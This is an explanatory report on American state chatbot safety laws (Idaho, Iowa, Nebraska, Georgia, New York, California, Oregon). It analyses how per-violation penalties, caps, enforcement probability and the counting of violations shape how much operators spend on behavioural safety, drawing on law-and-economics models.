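# How penalty structures shape how much AI firms spend on behavioural safety

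## What chatbot safety laws require and what breaking them costs

Chatbot safety laws govern how conversational AI behaves towards its users. American state legislatures passed most of them in 2025 and 2026. Some apply only to "companion" chatbots, which simulate a friend or a romantic partner, while others apply to any public service whose main purpose is conversation. The penalty for breaking them is usually a sum for each violation, and a few states also cap the total one company can pay.

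Behavioural safety is how reliably an AI system avoids harmful conduct towards its users, such as encouraging self-harm, talking with minors about sex or posing as a human or a therapist. Each instance of such conduct is a failure, whether or not anyone detects it. The legal duties fall on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to the public. An operator may train the underlying model itself or license one from a model provider. Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Georgia shield a model provider whose model reaches the public only through somebody else's chatbot.

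### What operators have to do

One of the three duties that recur across these laws is a crisis response for suicidal users. Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) requires an operator to adopt a protocol for prompts about suicidal ideation or self-harm, including reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. Idaho's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) contains almost the same sentence but omits self-harm. Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* requires much more. An operator needs methods for identifying users in danger, referrals to crisis services, measures against content that encourages or normalises severe harm, and an escalation procedure for repeated or severe signs of crisis. It must also publish a summary of the protocol and, once a year, the number of crisis referrals it issued.

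Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also require operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors, telling them to engage in sexual conduct, or sexually objectifying them. These states count a user as a minor only if the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, that the user is under 18, so an operator that never asks about age has few users who legally count as minors. Georgia closes part of that gap by including users whom the operator reasonably should have known to be minors. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), signed by Governor Kathy Hochul on 28 October 2026, closes nearly all of it by barring a list of features for every user unless the operator has checked that the user is an adult.

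Chatbots must also disclose that the user is talking to a machine. For minors, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska accept either a permanent on-screen disclaimer or a notice at the start of each session and every three hours after that. Georgia requires the notices for all users, and hourly ones for minors. A notice is easy to build. The same laws require reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or sentient, at least with minors. This is harder because people often ask companion chatbots to play a character and stay in it.

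New York's 2026 law goes well beyond these duties. Its twelve categories of "unsafe" features include flattery, outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, and using personal information the user gave more than twelve hours earlier.

The wording of a duty also determines what an operator can be penalised for. If the law requires "reasonable measures", one bad reply among millions breaches it only if the operator's measures were inadequate. New York instead defines the banned features by the outputs they generate "at any point" in an interaction, so an operator has much less room to defend itself by showing that it made a good effort. This is only a reading of the texts. The Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Georgia duties do not apply until July 2027, and Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog report from two days after the signing, found no regulation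 or court decision under the New York law.

### What the money buys

An operator can reduce its chatbot's failure rate by investing in behavioural safety, but it cannot reduce the rate to zero, because a language model can produce an unexpected reply to almost any prompt.

Much of the spending goes on classifiers, which are separate programs that score messages and trigger a block or a referral when the score passes a threshold. The law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that crisis features may require classifying a user's intent in real time, and that protocols for minors typically involve content filters and referrals to hotlines or human moderators. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more people in danger but also interrupts more harmless conversations, such as one about a sad film. Better classifiers ease this trade-off, and moderators can review doubtful cases,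 but the moderators' total wage bill rises with the number of conversations.

In safety training, developers train the model itself further on examples of good and bad replies so that it produces fewer bad ones. An operator that licenses its model from a provider can do less of this, and Orrick warns that such companies may have limited visibility into the product and control over it. They can choose a safer model, write stricter instructions for it and add filters around it. But they pay the penalty even when the model provider could fix the problem at the lowest cost.

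To check whether these measures work, operators have testers play distressed or under-age users, count the failures, and repeat the exercise when the model changes. California has made some of this testing compulsory. According to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires operators to complete a documented risk assessment before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and to undergo independent child safety audits.

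Age checks are a separate expense. Georgia requires them only before a user can access a feature that may generate sexually explicit material, and it accepts age estimation, account-based methods or identity documents. New York requires operators to offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. A user's own statement of age is enough only if the user says they are a minor.

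### The penalty clauses

A per-violation penalty is charged for each breach, and a total cap is the most an operator can be charged under a law, however many violations it commits. In most of these states, only the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can bring a case. Oregon and California also grant a private right of action, which lets an affected person sue and recover statutory damages, a fixed sum per violation, without proving how large the loss was.

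The table lists the main clauses. The terms for Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Georgia and New York's 2026 law come from the statutes. California's terms come from the law firm Orrick, and Oregon's come from Orrick's April survey. The figure for New York's earlier companion law comes from *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, by Manatt, another law firm. The last two rows concern frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems.

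| Law | Amount | Total cap on penalties | Who can sue | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho S 1297 | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater | $500,000 per operator | Attorney general | 1 July 2027 |
| Iowa SF 2417 | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater | $500,000 per operator | Attorney general | 1 July 2027 |
| Nebraska LB 525 | At least $1,000 per violation, plus actual damages | $500,000 per operator | Attorney general | 1 July 2027 |
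| Georgia SB 540 | Up to $10,000 per knowing violation, plus compensatory damages | None | Attorney general | 1 July 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | $1,000 statutory damages per violation | None | Affected persons | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | $1,000 statutory damages per violation, or actual damages if greater | None | Injured persons | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Up to $5,000 per negligent violation, $15,000 per intentional one | None | Includes children who suffer actual harm, under parts of the law | 1 July 2027 |
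| New York companion law (2025) | Up to $15,000 per day | None | Attorney general | 5 November 2025 |
| New York S9051B (2026) | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and surrender of profits | None | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 (frontier models) | Up to $1 million per violation | None | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (frontier models) | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for more | None | Attorney general | January 2027 |

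Bot Mutiny found a news report that gives 1 June 2027 as the start date of New York's 2026 law, but the bill text gives 1 January. Biometric Update's *Iowa law puts labeling AI reminder requirements on conversational chatbots* describes an Iowa law that took effect in July 2026, with a one-year grace period before enforcement.

The three capped laws are similar but treat actual damages differently. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) makes an operator liable for the capped penalty "or actual damages, whichever is greater". The Iowa General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services* likewise charges "the greater" of the two. Nebraska's law lists actual damages and the civil penalty as separate relief, and a court can grant both. Nebraska also sets a minimum penalty of $1,000 per violation, while Idaho and Iowa fix the penalty at $1,000.

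If a court finds 40 violations and $3 million in proven losses, the operator pays $3 million in Idaho or Iowa. In Nebraska it can owe at least $40,000 on top of that. If the same 40 violations cause no provable loss, the operator owes $40,000 in Idaho or Iowa and at least that in Nebraska. This could easily happen where a chatbot has talked about sex with a 14-year-old and the family has no medical bill to show. The $500,000 figure therefore limits penalties but not damages, and it matters most where harm is real but hard to value in money. Idaho's and Iowa's laws also leave open who would receive the damages, while Nebraska's attorney general can sue on behalf of "any person aggrieved".

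Georgia has no cap, but it penalises only "knowing" violations, and the attorney general may give operators 30 days to fix some first-time violations. Georgia counts each day, for each affected user, as a separate violation. The Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska laws and New York's 2026 law do not define "violation", so parties could dispute whether to count violations by message, user or day.

Oregon and California set the amount per violation as low as Idaho does, but they let private claimants sue instead of leaving that decision to one public office. Orrick expects class actions, in which many claimants sue together. To prevent such suits, Idaho's act creates no private right of action and cannot be used to "support" one under any other law.

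Colorado's chatbot law, HB 1263, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A breach counts as an unfair trade practice under the state's general consumer protection act, according to Orrick. The law sets no penalty amount of its own.

All the statutes quoted here also allow a court to issue an injunction, an order to stop the unlawful conduct. New York's attorney general can also seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of any algorithm trained on it, which could cost an operator far more than $25,000.

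The frontier-model laws carry the largest penalties, but they mostly punish failures of process and disclosure, and seldom a single output. California's SB 53 requires large developers (those with over $500 million in annual revenue) to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can sue large developers that fail to submit required reports or make false statements, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York to require ‘warning labels’ for social media*. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that the act also requires developers to alert regulators to threatening incidents within 72 hours. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm would not normally trigger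 either law, so the million-dollar penalties are a poor guide to what unsafe behaviour towards users costs a firm.

### How Georgia dropped its cap

A chatbot safety law does not have to include a penalty cap. Georgia's bill began with one, but legislators removed it within days, as shown by the successive texts and the dates in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

The first version of Georgia's *Senate Bill 540*, dated 20 February 2026, set a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation and capped each operator's total fines at $500,000. Much of its language matches the Idaho and Nebraska acts almost word for word, so the cap seems to have come from a shared template. Five days later, a Senate committee offered the *Substitute to SB 540*, which kept the $1,000 maximum but removed the cap. The version of *Senate Bill 540* that the Georgia Senate had passed by 6 March raised the maximum to $10,000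 per violation, still with no cap.

A House committee then changed what the figure applied to. Its *Substitute to SB 540* of 26 March introduced the word "knowing", the counting of violations by day and by user, and an optional 30-day period for fixing violations. It also narrowed the law from conversational AI services to companion chatbots. The final text kept all of these changes. Operators in Georgia therefore face far higher penalties than the first draft proposed, but for fewer products and only where the state can show they acted knowingly. Governor Brian Kemp signed the bill in May, according to the Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026).

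Iowa and New York also considered harsher terms than they enacted. A different chatbot bill before the Iowa General Assembly treated a breach as consumer fraud, with a civil penalty of up to $40,000 per violation, forty times the figure in the act that Iowa adopted. In New York, the bargaining was over who could sue. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), as introduced in January, let injured individuals claim punitive damages. If a user had harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would presume that the chatbot had contributed unless the company proved otherwise. The version that Hochul signed has no private right of action but keeps the $25,000 penalty.

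Industry has supported at least one capped law. A Google representative testified for the Idaho bill, saying it would set consistent safety standards across the industry, according to the local broadcaster KIVI-TV. This is weak evidence that companies favour caps, because a large company might also like other features of the bill, including its uniform duties and bar on private lawsuits.

### Federal pre-emption and the courts

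An operator has little reason to act on a penalty that a court or Congress is about to strike down. Under the American constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule known as pre-emption. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill, according to crypto.news' *Georgia AI chatbot bill heads to governor*. President Donald Trump has since warned states not to regulate AI, but his warning does not repeal their laws. Levy (2026), in the Associated Press article *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported at the end of October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI while states pressed on. Going into December 2026, pre-emption is a political risk to these laws but does not prevent states from enforcing them. An operator that delays spending in the hope of a federal override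 is gambling on an outcome that the lopsided Senate vote suggests is not especially likely.

Court challenges may be the nearer threat to these laws. In April 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Georgia's governor to veto the state's bill. CCIA's *Veto Request Letter on GA SB 540* (2026) argued that phrases such as "human-like relationship" are too vague for businesses to know whether they comply, and cited a federal appeals court ruling that invalidated a similarly worded rule on children's well-being. The governor signed the bill anyway. The argument still has some force, since Orrick lists two California laws on election deepfakes that a federal court has blocked in whole or in part. Vague duties such as New York's ban on flattery look more vulnerable to this kind of challenge than a requirement to show a suicide hotline number.

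### Deterrence and compensation

A payment for breaking the law can deter violations and compensate injured people for their losses. It deters when an operator foresees the cost and spends money to avoid it. The right amount for compensation depends on the size of the loss, but the right amount for deterrence depends on what it takes to change the operator's decision, which may be much more or much less than any one victim lost.

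Nebraska's law separates penalties from compensation. Civil penalties go to the State Treasurer and compensate nobody who used the chatbot, while actual damages correspond to what people lost. A dollar paid to the treasury costs the operator as much as a dollar paid to a family, so damages can also deter, provided the operator expects to pay them. Statutory damages fall between the two. A thousand dollars is poor compensation for a serious injury, but the prospect of many thousands of such claims could change how a company builds its product.

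A law can also do well at preventing harm and badly at collecting money, or the reverse. If the threat of a penalty led every operator to fix its chatbot in advance, the state would collect nothing even though the law had worked. If operators paid every claim promptly but changed nothing, victims would be compensated but future users would be no safer.

To deter violations, the penalty per violation, the cap on the total and the likelihood of collection must together give an operator enough reason to pay for safer behaviour. Half a million dollars may be more than a small start-up earns in a year but less than a large company spends on a handful of engineers, so the same clause can deter one operator and barely affect another.

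## How an expected penalty becomes safety spending

An operator that neglects behavioural safety saves money now and risks penalties later. How much it spends on safety depends on the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of paying it. If one failure in ten leads to a $1,000 penalty, the expected penalty is $100 per failure, and an operator that cares only about profit will treat this much like a guaranteed $100 charge.

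This analysis of penalties comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the argument to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and it also applies to a company deciding how many safety engineers to hire.

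### The operator's choice

Suppose an operator spends s dollars a year on safety and N(s) failures remain. Let F be the penalty per failure and p the probability of having to pay it. The operator's total cost for the year is

s + p × F × N(s)

and it picks the s that makes this sum smallest. More spending raises the first term and lowers the second. The operator should stop when the last dollar of safety spending saves exactly one dollar of expected penalty. In calculus, the condition is −p × F × N′(s) = 1, where N′(s) is the change in failures per extra dollar.

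An invented operator's chatbot fails N(s) = 20,000/(1 + s) times a year, where s is the operator's safety spending in millions of dollars a year. If the operator spends nothing, the chatbot fails 20,000 times a year. Spending $1 million reduces that to 10,000, $2 million to 6,667, $3 million to 5,000 and $4 million to 4,000. Each extra million prevents fewer failures than the one before because the operator fixes the easiest problems first. In this example, a failure does $1,000 of harm on average, which could mean that 999 failures in every 1,000 do no harm and one does $1 million of harm.

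If the operator pays a $1,000 penalty for every failure, the first million dollars of safety spending saves $10 million in penalties. The fourth million saves only $1 million, so it breaks even. Beyond $3.47 million, each extra dollar of spending saves less than a dollar in penalties, so the operator stops there and pays penalties on the remaining 4,472 failures.

If the operator pays for only one failure in ten, the first million spent on safety saves $1 million in penalties, and the operator stops spending at $0.41 million. This leaves more than three times as many failures as when it pays for every one. Raising the penalty to $10,000 restores the original spending.

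| Penalty per failure (F) | Probability of paying (p) | Expected penalty per failure | Safety spending | Failures left | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 | $1,000 | $3.47m | 4,472 | $4.47m |
| $1,000 | 0.1 | $100 | $0.41m | 14,142 | $14.14m |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | $1,000 | $3.47m | 4,472 | $4.47m |

For this operator, the stopping rule simplifies to 1 + s = √(pF/50), where pF is the expected penalty in dollars. A state therefore has to quadruple the expected penalty to halve the number of failures. If the expected penalty is $50 or less, the operator spends nothing on safety. At $1,000 per violation, as in Idaho and Iowa, this happens whenever the chance of paying for a failure is 5% or lower.

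Weak incentives are also easy to ignore. At p = 0.1 and F = $1,000, the operator's best plan costs $1.83 million in total, compared with $2 million for doing nothing. The plan spares users $5.9 million of harm but saves the company only about $170,000 a year, so a busy management team might reasonably never look into it.

Safety spending depends on the marginal penalty, which is the extra expected penalty from one more failure. Here it is p × F for every failure. If total penalties are capped, it falls to zero once an operator reaches the cap.

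### Matching the penalty to the harm

Most of the harm from a failure falls on the user, and a profit-maximising operator takes it into account only if somebody makes the operator pay. If society could set the operator's spending directly, it would minimise s + h × N(s), where h is the harm per failure. This is the operator's own problem with h in place of p × F. The operator therefore makes the choice society wants when p × F = h, or

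F = h/p

so the penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of paying. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, illustrate the rule with a harm of $1,000 and a 25% chance of detection, which call for a fine of $4,000. They trace the formula back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. In the invented example, a $1,000 penalty is right only if the state penalises every failure. If it penalises one in fifty, the penalty should be $50,000.

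Under the rule, 4,472 failures remain, because preventing the next one would cost more than $1,000. Anyone who thinks a chatbot must never encourage a child to self-harm, whatever prevention costs, will reject that trade. Polinsky and Shavell note that society need not count an offender's gains as a benefit, and that optimal sanctions and enforcement effort rise if it does not.

Enforcement costs raise the right penalty a little. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) separates the fixed cost of looking for violations from the variable costs of prosecuting and fining violators. The fine should include only the variable costs, since one more violation does not make the search more expensive. If the state detects a violation with probability p and then wins its case with probability q, the best fine is h/(pq) + c/q + k, where h is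 the harm, c is the cost of investigating and prosecuting, and k is the cost of imposing the fine. Suppose a failure does $1,000 of harm, the state detects 20% of failures and wins half of its cases, and it spends $200 on each case and $100 on imposing each fine. The penalty should be $10,000 + $400 + $100 = $10,500. Nearly all of this comes from dividing the harm by the low probability of being fined, so a legislature that gets that probability wrong will get the penalty badly wrong, however carefully it has estimated the other costs.

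A state can reach the same expected penalty with a higher fine or with more enforcement, but enforcement costs money. Economists since Becker have therefore concluded that, if offenders care only about the expected fine, the cheapest policy combines the highest possible fine with a low probability of detection (see Polinsky and Shavell's 2008 encyclopedia entry, *Law, Public Enforcement of*). Under that policy, the state can sensibly let the expected fine fall somewhat short of the harm, because it saves more on enforcement than society loses from the few extra violations.

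One reason not to set every fine at the maximum is that offenders often choose between a bad act and a worse one. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper who may also kill the victim. If both crimes carry the same sentence, the law does not deter the kidnapper from killing as well.

Flat penalties per violation have this flaw too. In Idaho, a missed disclosure notice and a sexual conversation with a minor could each cost an operator $1,000. Suppose the operator could prevent 500 missed notices for $100,000 and 150 sexual conversations for another $100,000, and that it is penalised for half of its violations. Preventing the missed notices would save it $250,000 in expected penalties, but preventing the conversations would save only $75,000, so it would pay to prevent only the missed notices. If the penalty for a sexual conversation were $10,000, preventing those would save $750,000,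 and the operator would pay to prevent both.

### Duties to take reasonable measures

The calculation so far applies strict liability, under which the operator pays for every failure. Many of the state duties instead require only reasonable measures. Polinsky and Shavell call this fault-based liability, and it changes the calculation considerably.

Under a fault rule, an operator that meets the standard owes nothing for the failures that remain, so it compares the total cost of complying with the total cost of falling short. Suppose that a court would accept $3.47 million of safety spending as reasonable. With a $1,000 penalty and a 10% chance of paying, the operator can spend $3.47 million and comply, or spend $0.41 million and expect to pay $1.41 million in penalties. The second option costs less, so it will not comply until the expected penalty passes $250 per failure. At a 10% chance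 of paying, that takes a penalty of just over $2,500, compared with the $10,000 that strict liability requires. The lower penalty is enough because complying removes all liability. Polinsky and Shavell make the general point that some fines below h/p still produce full compliance under a fault rule.

This advantage depends on courts knowing what precautions are adequate, and on operators being able to predict their rulings. Mistakes in either direction weaken the incentive to take care. If courts excuse 20% of careless operators and wrongly penalise 10% of careful ones, being careful reduces the expected penalty by only 70% as much as it would if courts made no mistakes. Fault rules also give a compliant operator no reason to limit how much people use its chatbot. Polinsky and Shavell compare this to a careful driver who ignores the risk that each extra mile creates. A companion app that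 meets the standard could double its users' hours of conversation, and so double its failures, without its operator owing anything more.

### Competing operators and their model provider

The hypothetical operator has no competitors and does all of its own safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers the closest formal model of the more common situation, in which one model provider serves several competing operators. Its example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

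The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each operator then bargains with the provider over the access fee, adds its own safety training, and decides how much to sell. Accidents cost the operators money through penalties and lost reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly.

Accident costs per unit sold equal b divided by the total amount of safety data raised to the power β. Tsoy takes this shape, known as a power law, from research on how language models' errors shrink as their training data grow. The operator then aims for a total safety level of

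k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where the symbols have these meanings:

- k is the total amount of safety data behind the operator's chatbot, including what the provider's training contributes.
- b is the accident cost per unit sold when the model has only its baseline safety training.
- β is how quickly accidents fall as safety data grow. If β = 1, doubling the data halves accidents. If β = 0.5, doubling the data cuts them by 29%.
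- A is how much profit the operator loses when its cost per unit rises by one. It grows with the operator's sales.
- λ is the cost of one more data point, including collecting it and training on it.

The operator supplies whatever part of k the provider has not already supplied, or nothing if the provider has done enough.

The stopping rule is the same as before, since the last data point costs λ and saves λ in accident costs. The invented operator is a special case with β = 1, λ = 1 and bA = 20, so the formula gives k = √20 ≈ 4.47. The model's baseline safety accounts for 1 of that, and the operator pays for the remaining 3.47.

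Doubling b multiplies k by 2^(1/(1+β)), so the total safety level rises by 41% if β = 1 and by 59% if β = 0.5. Despite the larger increase in safety investment, accidents fall by only 21% when β is 0.5, compared with 29% when β is 1, because each data point prevents fewer accidents.

Doubling fines does not double b, because b also includes the damage to the operator's reputation. If fines make up a fifth of b, doubling them raises b by 20% and k by about 10% (at β = 1). Fines can also fall on accidents that training cannot prevent. Those fines make the product less profitable, which reduces sales, so the operator has less to gain from making each sale safer.

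Competition has the opposite effect. A safer chatbot lowers an operator's costs and helps it take customers from its rivals, so operators invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. Under Tsoy's formulas, the excess is about 15% when β = 1 and there are two operators whose products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable. This doesn't mean the products are too safe, because neither joint profit nor the measure of market welfare in Tsoy's main analysis includes harm to users that the operators do not pay for.

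### How the incentive reaches the provider

If only operators pay for accidents, a provider's only incentive to improve safety is that it can charge higher fees. A safer model saves an operator money on accidents and on its own training, so access to the model is worth more to the operator. When the two bargain over the fee, the provider captures part of that added value.

The provider captures only part of the operators' savings, though. Suppose it could spend $700,000 on extra safety training that would save each of ten operators $100,000. The training is worth doing, since it saves $1 million in total. But if the provider gets half of the gain in each negotiation, its fees rise by only $500,000, so it will not do the training. The operators would be better off sharing the cost, but each one bargains separately.

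In Tsoy's model, the provider invests about a quarter of what would maximise the industry's joint profit if it has half of the bargaining power, it charges a flat subscription, and its data lose much of their value when applied to each operator's own task (a transfer exponent of 0.5). It invests even less if it charges per token, the unit of text that a language model processes. Charging per token raises the operator's cost of each sale, so each dollar the provider earns in fees reduces the operator's profit by more than a dollar.

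In Tsoy's model, the provider's underinvestment mostly wastes money and does not make chatbots less safe. As long as operators do some training of their own, they make up for what the provider leaves undone and still reach k. Real operators may be unable to do this. An operator that licenses its model and can only write instructions and add filters cannot repair bad training at any reasonable price, so the provider's underinvestment makes the chatbot less safe for users.

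Tsoy finds in an appendix that moving part of an existing penalty from operators to the provider changes neither investment nor profits, because the provider raises its fees to cover what it now expects to pay. Polinsky and Shavell similarly conclude that it doesn't matter whether a firm or its contractor is fined if they can shift the cost by contract, unless one of them is too poor to pay. On this reasoning, the clauses that shield upstream model providers in Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Georgia do less damage than they seem to.

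That conclusion is fragile because Tsoy's version of provider liability has the two sides negotiate both the fee and the operator's safety investment. A start-up that accepts a provider's standard terms negotiates neither, and it may also be too poor to pay.

### When a weak standard backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a badly placed rule can make AI products less safe than no rule at all. They study minimum safety standards, not fines per failure. In their model, a provider brings a product to some level of safety, an operator improves it further, and the two share revenue that rises with the final level. Each one's cost is a constant times the square of its own contribution.

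In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 without regulation, and a legal minimum of 0.49 for the operator alone lowers it to 0.49. If the two companies always split revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 without the law. Once the operator must reach 0.49 or leave the market, the provider can stop investing and the operator will reach 0.49 alone. The provider's profit rises, and the operator's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing. With a minimum of 0.38, the provider would again contribute nothing, and the operator would stop at 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the version of their model where safety is the only attribute, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some minimum for the operator alone makes the product less safe.

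Setting standards for both companies can avoid the problem. When the law in the example requires 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the operator, safety doubles to 1 and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each had wanted the other to invest more, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do so.

Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler costs and its lack of an explicit model of competition and bargaining. The two models also differ in how an operator reacts when the provider cuts back. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated operator adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so a cut by the provider makes the final product less safe by the same amount. Tsoy's operators make up any shortfall from a target level of safety, so a legal minimum below that target has no effect. Neither paper tests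 its assumption against data on real companies.

The four state laws that shield model providers resemble the risky arrangement, since they bind only the operator. They would backfire only if they set a standard slightly below the level of safety the market would have delivered anyway, and nobody has yet measured that level for chatbots. A penalty for every failure is less likely to backfire. When such a penalty is added to the same economic model and revenue shares are held fixed, the operator contributes more and the provider contributes as much as before.

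### Where the assumptions are weakest

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough to ensure compliance. For chatbot laws, this is the most important assumption, because most conversations are private and an attorney general will never see them. In the invented example, cutting the probability of paying the penalty from 1 to 0.1 reduced safety spending by 88%. The operator's own estimate of that probability also matters, as Polinsky and Shavell point out. A law that has not yet taken effect has no enforcement record on which to base an estimate. If companies are slow to notice a change in enforcement, hiring more investigators will have little effect at first.

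The main version of Tsoy's model also gives every operator the same costs. In an appendix that relaxes this assumption, operators that sell more invest more, because each improvement applies to more sales. The same is true in the invented example. An operator with four times as many users, and so 80,000 failures before any spending, would spend $7.94 million at an expected penalty of $1,000 and have 8,944 failures left. It would spend 2.3 times as much as the smaller company and have half the failure rate per user. A single penalty per violation can therefore produce quite different levels of safety across the industry, even if every company behaves rationally.

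Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risks and covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. A missed disclosure fits that description well, but a suicide after months of conversation fits it less well because such cases are too rare for an operator to estimate how many another million dollars would prevent. Tsoy also assumes that accident costs are small relative to the operators' margins, so the formula is more reliable for a modest rise in penalties than for one that could put a company out of business.

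In the model, safety spending never makes the product less useful. In practice, some users will leave if a stricter classifier keeps interrupting harmless conversations. An operator will count that lost revenue as part of the cost of safety and spend less than the formula predicts.

The last large assumption is that companies are risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 10% chance of losing $10,000 like a certain loss of $1,000. People who dislike risk are easier to deter. In an example from Kaplow's *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (1989), a 0.6% chance of a fine of 9.84 is just enough to stop a risk-averse person from doing something worth 0.1 to them, although the expected fine is only 0.059. A founder with everything invested in one company may be risk-averse, but a large company whose shareholders own many other stocks probably isn't. Kaplow also notes that even risk-averse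 offenders behave as if they were risk-neutral when they can insure against the fine at a fair price.

Offenders may respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size. Becker reported this as a common view among people with judicial experience. If it holds for companies, a 10% chance of paying $10,000 deters them less than the certainty of paying $1,000, and a legislature cannot fully make up for weak enforcement by raising the penalty.

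Companies also act through employees, who do not pay the penalty themselves. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a firm facing the right expected fine will pass the incentive on to its staff through pay and the threat of dismissal. But an employee can lose only a job and some savings, which may be small compared with the harm. A product manager whose bonus depends on how long users stay in conversation may take a risk that the company would reject after weighing the expected penalty.

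## Counting violations by message, user or day

Chatbot laws penalise operators per violation, and one conversation can contain a single violation or dozens, depending on how a court counts. Suppose a companion chatbot sends a 15-year-old 30 messages in one sitting, and 20 of them break the law by flirting with the user. A court that counts messages finds 20 violations, while a court that counts sessions, users or days finds one. At Idaho's $1,000 per violation, the operator owes $20,000 if the court counts messages and $1,000 otherwise. Under New York's 2026 law, which sets a maximum of $25,000 per violation, it owes up to $500,000 or up to $25,000.

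Counting by session, day or user gives different totals only when the behaviour repeats. The right half of the table assumes that the same teenager has two such conversations a day for 30 days.

| Unit | Violations in one conversation | At $1,000 | At $25,000 | Violations in the month | At $1,000 | At $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 20 | $20,000 | $500,000 | 1,200 | $1.2m | $30m |
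| Session | 1 | $1,000 | $25,000 | 60 | $60,000 | $1.5m |
| Day | 1 | $1,000 | $25,000 | 30 | $30,000 | $750,000 |
| User | 1 | $1,000 | $25,000 | 1 | $1,000 | $25,000 |

Over the month, counting messages instead of users multiplies the total penalty by 1,200, while charging New York's amount instead of Idaho's multiplies it by only 25. A legislature that debates the dollar amount but leaves "violation" undefined may therefore leave open the question that affects the total more.

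The $1,000 columns also apply to Iowa, Oregon and California's SB 243, and they show the minimum in Nebraska. Under California's SB 1119, the single conversation, counted by message, would cost up to $100,000 if the operator was negligent and up to $300,000 if it acted intentionally. Georgia's law counts each day for each affected user as a violation, so the month would cost up to $300,000 there if the operator acted knowingly. New York's 2025 companion law sets a penalty of up to $15,000 per day, or up to $450,000 for the month. In the three states with a $500,000 cap, counting by message would reach the cap after 25 such conversations, and counting by user would reach it after 500 users.

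### What "violation" means in Oregon

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) lets an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000 "for each violation", whichever is greater, but doesn't define "violation". The law firm Baker Botts calls the exposure substantial if each session counts as a violation. If each message counts, it thinks a single user could claim tens of thousands of dollars and a class action tens of millions. Another law firm, Miller Nash, points out in *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* that the attorney general cannot enforce the act, so judges and juries in private lawsuits will decide what counts as one violation, probably over several years.

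Both plaintiffs and operators can find support in the text. An individual can recover for "each" violation, which suggests that a single user can suffer several. But most of the duties concern the operator's systems rather than its chatbot's individual replies. The operator must have a protocol for detecting suicidal intent before it gives anyone access, and must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in minors. An operator that never took those measures has arguably broken one duty once, even if its chatbot then sends 20 flirtatious messages. Missed reminders are easier to count. Oregon requires a reminder at least every three hours for minors, so a seven-hour conversation without any contains two omissions.

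Claimants must also show that the violation caused a loss of money or property "or other injury in fact." Baker Botts calls this a low bar. Even so, a defendant could argue that a user hurt by one message cannot collect for the other 19.

### Fingerprint scans in Illinois

Illinois courts have already addressed this question for fingerprints. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get consent before collecting a fingerprint or face scan. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. Latrina Cothron, who worked for the restaurant chain White Castle, had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and use the company's computers. According to Midpage's *Cothron v. White Castle System* (2023), she alleged White Castle did not get her consent until 2018, ten years after the act took effect. The company argued that only the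 first scan could break the law, because after that it already had her fingerprint.

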